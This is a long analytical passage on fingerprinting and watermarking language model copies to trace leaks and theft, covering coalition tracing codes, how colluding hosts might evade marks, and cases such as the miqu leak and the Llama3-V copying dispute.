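The constant π²/2, about 4.93, holds only for large coalitions. Tardos's original constant was 100, and Laarhoven and de Weger proved that 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more.

### Putting the same fingerprint in several copies

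In a language model, a key takes the place of a scene, and the two versions are the fingerprint response and the ordinary reply. Before publishing the random design described below, several members of Nasery's team worked with Cheng and colleagues on a method that works by elimination. To catch a coalition of up to K members, the owner divides the recipients into K + 1 groups, makes one fingerprint for each group, and puts it in every copy outside that group. K members can belong to at most K groups, so at least one group contains none of them. The coalition's copies all have that group's fingerprint and agree on the response, so the coalition gives that response and the owner can rule out everyone in the group.

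The owner repeats this with the remaining recipients. If the owner could add fingerprints during the search, K(K + 1) log₂ N queries would be enough, or 132 for 2,048 copies and a coalition of three. But the owner must add fingerprints before release, so Cheng and colleagues prepare many random divisions in advance. The total then grows as K² log N + K⁴ log K, which is still modest.

Elimination works when the coalition refuses to answer whenever its copies disagree. It is riskier against majority voting, because a match then shows only that most members are outside the group, so clearing the group could clear a guilty recipient. It also fails against a coalition that gives a fingerprint response even when only one member's copy produces it.

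Cheng and colleagues proposed a separate set of fingerprints for every possible group of K recipients, to handle coalitions that can do anything when their copies' outputs differ. With 2,048 recipients and K = 3, there are about 1.4 billion groups, which they acknowledge is far too many.

Nasery and colleagues replaced these groups with random assignment:

1. The owner writes a pool of M fingerprints.
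2. Each fingerprint goes into each copy with probability p, independently of all the others, so one copy contains about Mp. The owner records which copy has which fingerprints.
3. On finding a suspect service, the owner sends all M keys.
4. Each match adds one point to every copy that contains the matching fingerprint.
5. The owner accuses the recipient whose copy has the highest score.

If one recipient, acting alone, leaks a copy, all its fingerprints match and it scores about Mp. Any other copy contains a fraction p of those fingerprints by chance and scores about Mp². The paper prints N instead of M in both expressions, but N is the number of copies. With M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, the two scores are about 498 and 121.

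### Three recipients among 2,048

Nasery and colleagues tested the design with 2,048 copies and coalitions of three recipients, assigning each fingerprint to each copy with probability p = 0.243. Identification was nearly perfect once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

This works because the three members can't detect the fingerprints they all share by comparing copies. All three have a given fingerprint with probability 0.243³, or about 1.4%, so they share about 29 of the 2,048. Under the unanimity assumption they give all 29 responses, while an innocent copy contains only about 7 of those fingerprints.

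The table extends this calculation to the other strategies, with a pool of 2,048. The scores are expected values calculated from the design, assuming every fingerprint works. The last column gives the estimated highest score among the 2,045 innocent copies.

| Coalition's strategy | Matches | Score of each member | Average innocent score | Highest innocent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on disagreement | 29 | 29 | 7 | 16 |
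| Majority answer | 304 | 212 | 74 | 100 |
| Minority answer | 885 | 315 | 215 | 260 |
| Most confusing mix | 217 | 92 | 53 | 75 |

Refusing to answer works poorly against this design. Each match then comes from a fingerprint that all three members have, so all three get the maximum score and the owner can name the whole coalition. Giving the minority answer hides the members much better, because it produces hundreds of matches that also raise the scores of innocent recipients.

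In the mix, the coalition gives the 29 shared responses and about 188 that only one member has, split evenly among the members. With fewer of these extra matches, the 29 would stand out too much, but adding more would eventually incriminate the members, because each one adds a third of a point to a member on average and only 0.243 points to an innocent copy.

That comparison also limits the choice of p. If p were above 1/c, extra matches would raise the scores of innocent copies more than those of members, and a coalition could hide by giving as many fingerprint responses as possible. If p were much smaller, the members would share hardly any fingerprints. Three members would share 9 or 10 of the 2,048 fingerprints if p were one sixth, compared with 29 at 0.243.

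### What the proof guarantees

Nasery and colleagues prove that the owner identifies a member of any coalition of size c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the size of the pool is of the order of

M = O(2ᶜ cᶜ⁺¹ log(N/δ))

In outline, the argument starts with the U fingerprints that all c members share. The service gives all U responses. Suppose it also gives x responses that only some members have. Each of these adds a point to at least one member's score, so the members' scores total at least cU + x, and at least one member scores U + x/c or more.

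An innocent copy's score is like a count of heads in U + x tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Setting p to 1/(2c) gives an average of (U + x)/(2c). The top-scoring member is therefore ahead of the average innocent copy by at least

U(1 − 1/(2c)) + x/(2c)

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular innocent copy closes this gap is at most exp(−2 × gap²/(U + x)). To make this chance as large as possible, the coalition chooses x so that the matches total 2(c − 1)U, and the chance is then at most exp(−4U(c − 1)/c²). Keeping it below δ/N requires U to grow roughly in proportion to c log(N/δ).

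The owner needs many fingerprints mainly because all c members of the coalition must share some of them. They share any given fingerprint with probability (1/(2c))ᶜ, so the owner needs about (2c)ᶜ fingerprints in the pool for each one they share. Multiplying (2c)ᶜ by c log(N/δ) gives the size in the theorem. This size grows only logarithmically with the number of copies N, but much faster with the size of the coalition.

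For the theorem's guarantee to hold, each copy must contain about 410 fingerprints for a coalition of two, 5,600 for three and 106,000 for four. These numbers are calculated from the proof's constants with N = 2,048, δ = 0.01 and p = 1/(2c). In experiments, Nasery and colleagues embedded 24,576 fingerprints in one model, more than four times the number required for three recipients and less than a quarter of the number required for four.

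The experiment needed only about 500 fingerprints per copy for three recipients, roughly one-eleventh of the number required by the guarantee. The guarantee requires more because it uses a smaller p and its inequalities overestimate how much the scores of innocent recipients vary. A rough calculation using the normal distribution and the experiment's margin gives about 4,500 fingerprints per copy for a coalition of four and 60,000 for five. Random assignment with simple counting could therefore work in practice against four recipients, but five would probably require more fingerprints than anyone has shown to fit in this model.

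An investigation also uses up many fingerprints. The owner sends all 2,048 keys to the suspect service, and if we cautiously assume that the host learns every key it receives, none can safely be reused with any recipient. A copy with 24,576 fingerprints could hold 49 independent sets of about 500, enough for 49 investigations.

### Would a Tardos code need fewer fingerprints?

The number of fingerprints in the theorem grows exponentially with the size of the coalition, while the number of scenes in a Tardos code grows only with the square of that size. The two problems have the same structure, so an owner could in principle use a Tardos code to assign fingerprints. The figures that follow are inferred from the theory of film tracing, and neither group proved them for language models.

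The owner would draw a separate probability for each fingerprint instead of using the same p for all, and would replace the simple count with the weighted score. For 2,048 copies and a 1% risk of accusing an innocent recipient, Laarhoven and de Weger's constant of 23.79 gives a pool of about 2,600 fingerprints for a coalition of three and 4,700 for a coalition of four. Each copy would contain half the pool on average, or about 1,300 and 2,300 fingerprints respectively. With about 21,000 fingerprints per copy, the guarantee would cover coalitions of twelve.

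Varying the probability works better because it protects against two opposite strategies at once. A coalition that hides every disputed response still gives the responses that all its members share, and many of these come from fingerprints that most copies contain. A coalition that gives disputed responses freely will reveal some that very few copies contain, and each of those is strong evidence against its holder. The members can see which of them have a fingerprint but not how common it is among the other recipients, so they can't adapt their strategy to it. With a single p, the owner has to compromise between protecting against one strategy and protecting against the other.

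For a coalition of two, simple counting needs fewer fingerprints per copy for its guarantee than the Tardos code does, 410 compared with about 580. For coalitions of three or more, the Tardos code needs fewer.

However, the weighted score depends more heavily on the marking assumption. It treats a missing response as evidence against recipients whose copies lack the fingerprint, but the leaked copy may have lost that fingerprint in fine-tuning. The owner could instead use Tardos's original score, which ignores missing responses. For this score, the best constant Laarhoven and de Weger quote for all coalition sizes is 85, which means about 4,700 fingerprints per copy for a coalition of three. A copy with 24,576 fingerprints could then cover coalitions of up to six, compared with twelve for the weighted score, which is still more than the theorem for simple counting guarantees.

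With language models, the owner could also create more than two versions of each fingerprint by training every copy on the same key but giving different copies different responses from the Perinucleus shortlist. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, took this approach with small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. Each copy learned its own labels for the same 1,000 secret pictures, with ten possible labels per picture.

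They also reduced the number of queries. After each picture, the owner updates the odds that each recipient is guilty and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accuse someone or to clear everyone. The unused pictures stay secret for the next case. The owner of a language model could do the same with keys, and this would matter even more because the full pool contains thousands of them.

### Where the assumptions can fail

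Fine-tuning causes the most obvious difficulty, because a fingerprint counts as shared only if it still works in every member's copy. If three recipients fine-tuned their copies separately and each fingerprint had a 0.6 chance of surviving in each copy, roughly as in the Alpaca test, only 0.6³, or 22%, of the shared fingerprints would still work in all three, leaving about 6 of the 29. If the coalition then refused to answer whenever its copies disagreed, there would be about a one in three chance that some innocent copy contained all six and tied with the members.

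Restoring the original 29 would take a pool of about 9,500, or 2,300 fingerprints per copy. The loss would be smaller if the same weak fingerprints failed in all three copies, which is plausible when the recipients train on similar data.

Even when fingerprints are lost, the owner can protect innocent recipients by setting a minimum score for accusation. Without one, the owner always accuses the recipient with the highest score, even if the coalition has hidden every useful response. Because the fingerprints were assigned at random, the owner can calculate how an innocent copy's score should vary for a given list of matches. With 29 matches and p = 0.243, there is less than a 1% chance that any of 2,045 innocent copies contains 19 or more of the matching fingerprints. An owner who accuses only at 19 or above will rarely blame the wrong recipient, but will miss more coalitions after heavy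 fine-tuning.

The theorem covers only coalitions in which every model is a marked copy. A coalition can break unanimity by adding a model that the owner never marked. If the service refuses to answer whenever this outside model disagrees, it never returns a fingerprint response. But an unrelated model would also make the service refuse many ordinary queries, because different models often begin their replies differently. With two outside models and one marked copy, a majority vote would hide every fingerprint, but the outside models would also decide most of the other replies, so the host would gain little from the marked copy. A close unmarked relative, such as the public model the owner started from, would be more useful to a coalition.

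Cheng and colleagues argue that coalitions will stay small because running several models is expensive. They estimate that refusing to answer when the copies disagree multiplies the cost of each reply by at least c, and that a majority vote multiplies it by at least c/2. These estimates hold if every copy generates every reply in full, but a Perinucleus response depends on its first token, so a coalition could compare only that token and let one copy write the rest. For a query of 100 tokens and a reply of 900, three copies would then process about 1,200 tokens instead of 3,000, a fifth more than one copy would. The host would still need enough memory for three copies, but the extra cost of each reply would deter few businesses.

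Even when all the assumptions hold, the owner is guaranteed to find only one member of the coalition. Cohen and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee more, because the coalition can always leak one member's copy unchanged, and that copy contains no evidence of the others. Identifying one member may be enough to start legal proceedings in which the owner sees the weights. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) relies on this, using queries to identify one member and a second mark in the weights, which can store much more information, to identify the rest.

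### Averaging the weights

A coalition can average the weights of its copies into one model instead of running several. This needs no training data and very little computing, and the merged model takes no more computing to run than the original. Cheng and colleagues call merging a weak attack because fingerprints survived it in the tests they cite.

The merging tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this for small coalitions. Most fingerprints survived an equal merge with the base model, so an average of two copies would probably respond to both recipients' sets. In an average of five copies, each has a weight of 0.2, and only about 12% of fingerprints survived at that weight. Fewer of the separate fingerprints would therefore survive as the coalition grew.

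Shared fingerprints should survive averaging better, because averaging copies that have learned the same response preserves most of that learning. If two of three copies have learned a response, it gets a weight of two thirds, close to the 0.7 at which 86% to 90% of fingerprints survived in merging tests. Averaging would then work much like a majority vote, and random assignment works well against majority votes. However, those tests merged a marked copy with an unmarked model, while a coalition merges copies that have each learned several hundred other fingerprints.

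Averaging two copies of an image classifier destroyed most of their marks in one study, which is a warning for language models. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without exchanging their data and each receives a copy. Each copy learned its own labels for secret pictures. Averaging barely affected the model's ordinary accuracy, but it damaged the marks more than any other change in the comparison. The averaged model often gave a label that neither copy had learned. That violates the marking assumption, and a Tardos code can't extract much evidence from such labels.

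Their solution is to simulate the attack while training each copy. The owner averages the copy with some of the others and adjusts it so that the average gives one of the two labels the copies were meant to learn. With 20 participants and 250 secret pictures, the method identified at least one member of every two-member coalition in 100 random trials, for both combinations of model and dataset in the main comparison. Against five-member coalitions, it succeeded in every trial on one combination but failed in 54% on the other.

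The owner of a language model could simulate averaging during training in the same way, much as meta-learning simulates fine-tuning. This would take a lot of compute, because each training step would involve several copies with billions of parameters, and the owner might have thousands of recipients instead of 20.

*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) also tested a Tardos code under averaging, but put the code in the weights of a classifier that monitors interference with satellite navigation. With ten simulated stations, the method traced 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies and accused no innocent station. The paper's limit on false accusations holds for any pattern of marks that the owner recovers, even if the attack has systematically damaged them. It requires only that the innocent stations' codes are independent of the leaked copy, which supports using a threshold for fingerprints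 in the same way. However, reading marks from weights is much easier than inferring them from replies, so the success rate is weak evidence about tracing through an API.

A fingerprinting scheme can also make averaging useless. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate pictures from text. The method rearranges and rescales some weights and flips their signs, differently in each copy, without changing the copy's output. The weights no longer line up between copies, so averaging two copies produces a badly damaged model. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the score rose from 23 for a normal copy to 79 for an average of two.

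They chose this approach over tracing codes partly because existing marks for image models hold too few bits, an objection that scalable fingerprints largely remove for language models. They also wanted to prevent the leak rather than identify the culprits afterwards. But each copy still works normally on its own, so misaligned weights don't stop a coalition from running its copies side by side and comparing their replies. An owner would need shared fingerprints to defend against that, whether or not the weights are transformed.

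## Does a larger number help against a host determined to avoid detection?

A larger number of fingerprints helps when they fail independently. But a host who wants to avoid detection will look for a weakness they all share. If there is one, the larger number doesn't help, because whatever disables one fingerprint disables the rest.

### Separate failures and shared failures

Suppose 70% of a copy's fingerprints still work on average, and the owner requires at least 60% of the replies to match. The table compares two ways of reaching that average. In the middle column, each fingerprint independently has a 70% chance of working. In the last column, there is a 70% chance that they all work and a 30% chance that the host has disabled them all.

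| Matches required | Chance of missing the copy, separate failures | Chance of missing the copy, shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 15% | 30% |
| 60 of 100 | about 1% | 30% |
| 600 of 1,000 | less than 1 in a billion | 30% |

Most real cases lie between these two. If the outcomes of any two fingerprints have correlation ρ, then n fingerprints are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a hundred fingerprints are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and 24,576 are equivalent to about 20. The owner in the example would then miss the copy about one time in six, no matter how many keys the test included.

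Fingerprints have already failed together in ordinary use. In the system prompt tests by Nasery and colleagues, detection fell by almost the same amount with 4,096 fingerprints as with 1,024. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of a model with 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints, none survived in any copy. If each fingerprint had even an independent 1% chance of surviving, a copy would lose all of them only about once in 30,000 attempts. A larger set trained in the same way would probably have disappeared too.

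Gloaguen and colleagues similarly concluded from tests on compressed models that enlarging the set of pairs is not enough. At 4 bits, 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints were unreliable in two of three models, while their own watermark passed in all three with about as many queries.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (September 2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that a host could deliberately evade detection under ten fingerprinting schemes, including the scalable one, with little loss of utility. The study shares authors with the scalable scheme.

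### Which guarantees still hold

A host can escape detection by hiding matches, but the limit on false accusations still holds. That limit depends only on the owner's random choice of responses, so hiding matches can't make an innocent host look guilty.

The coalition theorem is more vulnerable. It assumes that a service gives any reply that all the coalition's copies agree on, and a determined host may change such replies. In the earlier example, three of 2,048 recipients shared about 29 fingerprints from a pool of 2,048. If their service hid 95% of those responses, one or two would be left. A pool 20 times as large would bring the number left back to about 29. Each copy would then carry about 10,000 fingerprints, fewer than Nasery and colleagues have put into one model. If the service hid 99%, each copy would need about 50,000, twice as many as they have shown to fit, and no pool would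 be large enough if it hid them all.

An owner who keeps spare fingerprints also assumes that a host who discovers some fingerprints learns nothing useful about the rest. If all the fingerprints follow a pattern the host can recognise, the spares are no safer than the ones the owner has already used.

### What safer fingerprints would cost

Nasery, Contente and colleagues make four recommendations:

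- Queries should look like those of ordinary users.
- Responses should not stand out in the model's probabilities.
- Verification should not depend on exact recall of a memorised reply.
- Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and a host should not be able to discover them by prompting the model.

The keys in Perinucleus fingerprints are already natural queries, and GPT-5 mini flagged none of them when Gloaguen and colleagues used it as a filter. But natural keys persist less well through fine-tuning, because they resemble the text on which hosts fine-tune their copies. Nasery and colleagues found that gibberish keys lasted longer than English ones when both had random responses.

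Making the responses less conspicuous also makes the fingerprint less persistent. *KinGuard* describes this as a paradox, because the more firmly a model memorises a fixed reply, the more the fingerprint stands out, but the model forgets weakly learned fingerprints during fine-tuning.

Weak fingerprints also take more queries to detect. Suppose the owner picks each response from a shortlist of 100 tokens, so an innocent model matches at most 1% of the keys. If the marked copy always gave the chosen responses, three matches out of three would keep the risk of a false accusation at one in a million. If it gave each response only 10% of the time, the owner would need about 250 keys and 14 matches to keep the risk that low. A large stock of fingerprints would help here, but a service that always picks the most likely token would never return these low-probability responses, and a little fine-tuning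 could restore their original probabilities.

Making fingerprints independent also tends to make them less persistent. Yue and colleagues tied 500 keys to one invented place name, so the keys probably reinforced one another, but they also shared a single point of failure. Independent fingerprints avoid that weakness but lose the reinforcement.

Fingerprints that don't rely on exact recall can require more access to the model or provide weaker evidence. *EverTracer* tests whether a model has memorised private texts by checking the probabilities it gives to their tokens. Many services return only text, so the owner could not run this test on them.

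*KinGuard* needs only a model's text output. It trains the model on more than 300 short narratives about six invented members of two families. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each narrative and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. The score is the chance that a private narrative gets a closer match than an unrelated control text, so guessing would score 50%. Marked models scored 100% at first and between 62% and 100% after fine-tuning, depending on the model and the data. An unmarked model scored 55%, so a score of 62% is weak evidence that a model is marked. The test still compares wording, so it reduces the need for exact recall but doesn't remove it.

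### A watermark in one subject

Gloaguen and colleagues replace memorised replies with a green-and-red watermark that, in their main experiments, appears only in French. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is green.

The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. On French text, the software adds 4 to the teacher's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds relative to any non-green token by about 55. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, this change would raise it to about 95%. The owner trains the marked model to imitate these altered probabilities. On other text, training penalizes the marked model whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the original did.

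To test a service, the owner sends Q French questions, joins the replies together and counts the green tokens. If g is the green share of N tokens, the basic test statistic is

z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / N)

An unmarked model should give a z near zero. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the owner claims the model when z exceeds about 3.1. The experiments used 1,000 replies of up to 200 tokens, at most 200,000 in total. In the ideal case, a green share of 25.3% would be enough. The actual test requires a somewhat larger share because it ignores repeated tokens and corrects for extra variation. It can still detect a watermark that a host has greatly weakened.

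In all three models tested, the watermark survived even fine-tuning on French conversations and rewriting by a tool designed to remove such watermarks. The 1,000 queries cost about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices. This method resisted evasion best among the ten that Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested.

Most of the harm from marking falls on French speakers. GPT-5 mini rated Llama-3.1-8B's French replies at 6.90 out of 10 before marking and 4.82 after, although Llama's score on a French benchmark fell by only a point. The mark may also make a model harder to improve in French. Fine-tuning on French conversations raised unmarked Qwen2.5-3B's benchmark score by four points but the marked version's by only two. Fine-tuning on Galician helped both versions about equally.

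The choice of subject also affects how easily a watermark can be detected. Sun and colleagues put the watermark into mathematical answers and could detect it after one kind of fine-tuning but not after the other three they tried. Mathematics gives a model less freedom in choosing words, so each reply contains less evidence of the watermark, and Gloaguen and colleagues advise choosing a subject with more freedom. Sun and colleagues also used LoRA to train the watermark into the model, so their result does not show that a French watermark would fail in the same way.

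### Patterns of meaning

In their own method, PROSE, Sun and colleagues define the patterns of meaning in its concluding sentences with Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of actions, things and the relations between them. "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" has much the same graph as "After the values are added, the result comes to 42." Replacing the particular verbs, names and numbers with general categories leaves a template that fits many sentences.

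The owner writes four secret templates for the last sentence of an answer on a chosen subject. A stronger model then answers questions on that subject, ending each answer with a sentence that fits a template, and software discards answers whose last sentence doesn't fit closely enough. The owner fine-tunes their own model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary ones. To test a service, the owner sends it 100 new questions, and an automated judge counts the answers whose last sentence fits any of the templates.

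PROSE passed all 57 tests, which covered 19 conditions in each of three models. After fine-tuning on four datasets, between 87% and 99% of the conclusions still fitted a template. On questions from five other benchmarks, the marked model produced no matches.

The guarantee against false accusations is weaker than the one for Perinucleus fingerprints. To estimate how often unmarked models match, Sun and colleagues checked 100 mathematical answers from each of three such models and found no matches. But another unmarked model might naturally end its answers in a similar way, and if it did so 15% of the time, the test would wrongly flag it a few times in every hundred attempts.

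The evidence on utility is also limited. The marked model scored 65% on GSM8K, compared with 56% before marking, but it had just been trained on a stronger model's answers, and that training could hide any damage from the mark. Most benchmark scores come from only about 100 questions, so a change of a few points could be chance.

PROSE can also survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers. When 5% of 1,000 training questions were mathematical, 57 of the new model's 100 test answers matched. This helps an owner who wants to catch this kind of copying, but it also means that a match does not prove the service has the owner's weights, because its model may have learned the pattern from the answers alone.

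### How many recipients could these marks tell apart?

The French watermark and PROSE would both need a different secret for each recipient to identify who leaked a copy. The estimates below are calculated from the designs, not measured in experiments.

For the French watermark, the owner could give each recipient a different key for choosing green tokens. There are more than enough keys, and the owner could check one set of replies against every recipient's key without extra queries. With 2,048 recipients, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per key would wrongly flag about two of them. Lowering the overall risk of a false alarm to 1% would require z to exceed about 4.4 instead of 3.1, which takes roughly twice as many replies. The owner would have to train each copy separately, as with Perinucleus fingerprints.

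Coalitions are a bigger problem, because copies with different keys would differ most in French, and recipients who compared them might discover the subject. The owner could instead use several subjects and give each copy one of two keys for every subject. Eleven subjects would distinguish 2,048 honest recipients. But the Tardos code discussed earlier needs about 2,600 positions, each with its own subject, to guarantee tracing a coalition of three, and it is hard to imagine that many subjects distinct enough to carry separate watermarks.

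PROSE has a similar limit. If an owner wrote 20 templates and gave each recipient four, there would be 4,845 possible combinations. The owner could identify a single leaker from the templates in the replies if the judge could tell the templates apart. But two recipients with no templates in common could alternate between their copies, so the owner would see eight templates. Four templates can be chosen from those eight in 70 ways, so if 2,048 combinations were in use, about 29 innocent recipients would also match the replies. More templates would help, but each has to sound natural and be rare in other models' answers.

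Work on separate identities has begun with *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which concerns models that use only some of their weights for each token.

An owner could also put one robust mark in every copy and add a different set of Perinucleus fingerprints to each. The shared mark would show that a service runs the model or one derived from it, and the fingerprints could identify the recipient. If the host had disabled the fingerprints, the owner would still have evidence of a leak but would not know whose copy had leaked.

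## When would fingerprints reveal a leak or theft in practice, and what can other methods do?

An owner can test a copy for fingerprints only after finding it. In two well-known cases from 2024, people noticed the copy because somebody had published it, and they used ordinary clues to trace its source. In a third case, from 2026, the stolen models may have been too unfinished to contain any fingerprints.

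### The miqu leak

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted the language model "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users suspected it came from the French company Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model".

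This is the semi-open situation that Nasery and colleagues describe, and Mistral had marked the copy before handing it over, as their scheme requires. But Mensch did not explain what the watermark was or how Mistral knew which customer was responsible. Mistral could have found out from a separate mark for each customer, from a confession, or because only one customer had that version. The case is therefore evidence that an owner marked an early-access copy, but not that the mark identified the leaker.

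Mensch responded mildly in public, opening a discussion titled *Might consider attribution* on the model's Hugging Face page. One user there asked whether quantization had removed the watermark, and another replied that Mistral had itself given the quantized version to its partners. If so, Mistral could have checked that the watermark survived quantization before it released any copies. An owner using Perinucleus fingerprints would need to make the same check, since compressing a model to 4 bits can disable them.

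Other users soon converted the leaked files back to full precision and published the results. All these versions would contain the original recipient's marks, except any lost in the conversion. Fingerprints could have helped Mistral find the customer whose copy leaked, but not the people who passed it on.

Mistral also didn't need API access, because anybody could download the weights. For a leak like this, a mark that the owner reads directly from the weights would work too, and it could hold far more information than a set of the model's replies.

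### Llama3-V and the bamboo characters

In 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that reads both images and text, and it attracted wide attention. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, Hugging Face user pzc163 then accused them of copying a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The two projects had the same structure and configuration, and much of the code differed only in formatting and variable names. Llama3-V also used special tokens that the MiniCPM team had invented.

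These similarities pointed to copied code, but two developers can train different weights with the same code. The MiniCPM team therefore tested what the suspected model had learned. They had trained their own model to read characters written on bamboo during China's Warring States period, more than 2,200 years ago. The team had labelled the training images from recent scans and had not yet published them, so an independently trained model should not have had this skill.

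The team ran 1,000 of the images through several models built on Llama 3 and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. The answers from Llama3-V and MiniCPM matched on 87% of the images, while those from the other pairs never matched.

The errors are even stronger evidence. MiniCPM misread 236 images and Llama3-V misread 194, with 182 misread by both. If the errors were unrelated, both models would have misread only about 46 of the same images. The models agreed on 87% of images, or 870, but both read only 752 correctly, so they gave the same wrong answer on roughly 118. Some shared errors could come from characters that are hard for any model, but difficulty alone would not explain why the two models chose the same wrong character so often.

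The team also added random noise to MiniCPM's weights, as another user had suggested, and the noisy version scored almost the same as Llama3-V. Peng reports in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* that the two students apologised to the original authors, acknowledged that the architecture was "very similar" and said they had taken the model down.

The bamboo images worked much like embedded fingerprints, although the team had trained the model on them to make it more useful. The images served as secret keys, and the model's readings were responses that other models could not give. An owner could plan for this by keeping some specialised training data private. However, this data has no guarantee like the 1/k limit for Perinucleus fingerprints, because nobody chose the answers at random. The owner has to use comparisons with other models to argue that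 the match is not a coincidence.

### The Fireworks breach

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and helps them train their own. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, 2026, and attributed it to a criminal group seeking money. On October 24, intruders used an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines.

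Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. It does not mention fingerprints or any stolen model appearing elsewhere.

"Incomplete" could mean that the thieves got only part of a file, in which case the model might not run, or that the customer had not finished training the model. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, uses a Chinese phrase for "unfinished model weights", which fits the second meaning better. An unfinished model can still be valuable, because a thief can use it as it is or continue training it.

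Owners usually add fingerprints after training, so an unfinished model would normally have none. A customer could instead fingerprint the starting model before uploading it to a company like Fireworks. Every version saved during training would then contain fingerprints, although fewer would still work as training went on. The customer could cheaply add a new set to the finished model before release.

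### When a test can succeed

Fingerprints can reveal a copy only if the owner added them before the model was leaked or stolen, and enough of them still work. The owner also has to find the copy and be able to query it.

The owner cannot query a stolen copy if a company uses it only internally, a government studies the weights in secret, or a thief privately sells the file to a buyer who never offers it to the public. Fingerprints would help in these cases only if the owner later got access to the copy, for example during a lawsuit or a police investigation.

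A stolen model can be hard to find even when it runs in a public service. Users noticed miqu because it was unusually good, and Llama3-V because its developers advertised it. A host who renamed a stolen model and used it in a customer support product would attract less attention. The owner would have to guess which of thousands of products to test.

Suppose half of all stolen copies end up on a service that the owner can query, and the owner tests half of those services. A test that catches 99% of copies would then find about 25% of the thefts. Embedding more fingerprints might make the test almost perfect, but the owner would still find only about 25% of the thefts. To do better, the owner would have to search more widely or prevent theft.

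A match can also be misleading about what the thief took. According to 杨, the group behind the Fireworks attack wanted access tokens, which let the holder use a hosted model at somebody else's expense. Such groups resell the access through illegal gateways. If the hosted model contained fingerprints, the gateway would forward a key to the legitimate service and return the right response, even though nobody had stolen the weights.

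An owner who runs the legitimate service can check whether the gateway is forwarding queries to it by looking for the key in the service's logs at the moment of the test. If the key appears, the gateway is forwarding queries, and if it doesn't, the gateway is more likely to be running a copy. Where another company hosts the model, the owner would need that company's logs or a separate set of fingerprints for the copy that company hosts.

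### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. Alpaca, the dataset Nasery and colleagues used to test persistence, is an example of such training data, because another language model wrote its 52,000 replies.

Key-response fingerprints are unlikely to pass to the new model, because it learns from answers to questions its developer chose, and the developer does not know the keys. Suppose that keys and questions are ordinary 16-token sentences with a perplexity of 10. A random question is then identical to a given key with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and a developer who sent a billion questions would have about a one in 400 chance of sending any of 24,576 keys. Even if the developer did send a key, one fingerprint response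 among a billion answers would teach the new model very little.

Some of the changes made by fingerprinting could still carry over to a new model if its developer copies more than ordinary answers. For example, a host that already has the weights could train the new model to match the marked model's full probabilities on a huge range of text. An owner could measure this carry-over before release by distilling a marked model and sending every key to the distilled copy.

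Marks in a model's everyday writing pass to a new model much more easily, because they appear in the answers it learns from. PROSE survived distillation for this reason. Researchers call a text watermark "radioactive" if it leaves detectable traces in a model trained on the watermarked text. The watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues put into French text should pass on only if the developer collects French answers, which a developer who wants an English model might not do.

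No marking scheme can stop distillation. Cheng and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited access to a model's answers can eventually reproduce its behavior. They also show that a sufficient number of answers is about

C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how complicated the model could be, ε is the average squared error that the copier will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. For a language model, d is at least roughly the number of weights. With 8 billion weights and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 800 billion answers, multiplied by C.

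An owner who capped each customer's queries at that theoretical number would prevent almost no distillation. The number applies to a copier who starts with nothing, but most developers start with a model that can already write and reason, so they need far fewer answers to copy a particular skill.

Distillation also makes a match harder to interpret. A key-response match suggests that someone copied the weights, because distillation rarely passes the pairs on. A match on a pattern in the writing could mean that someone either copied the weights or trained on the model's answers. If an owner uses both marks and finds the writing pattern but no working fingerprint, distillation is a likely explanation, but a host could also have copied the weights and disabled the fingerprints.

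### OML 1.0: a licence backed by a deposit

A host who has signed a contract with the owner is easier to police than a thief. OML 1.0, a protocol by Cheng and colleagues, combines fingerprints with a deposit that the host loses for using the model without reporting it. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Like the licensing scheme that Oh and colleagues describe, it makes hosts request permission for every query and uses secret keys to check that they do:

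1. A host signs a licence, puts down the deposit and receives a fingerprinted copy from an auditing platform.
2. The host sends each user's query to the platform, which records it for billing and returns a signed permission.
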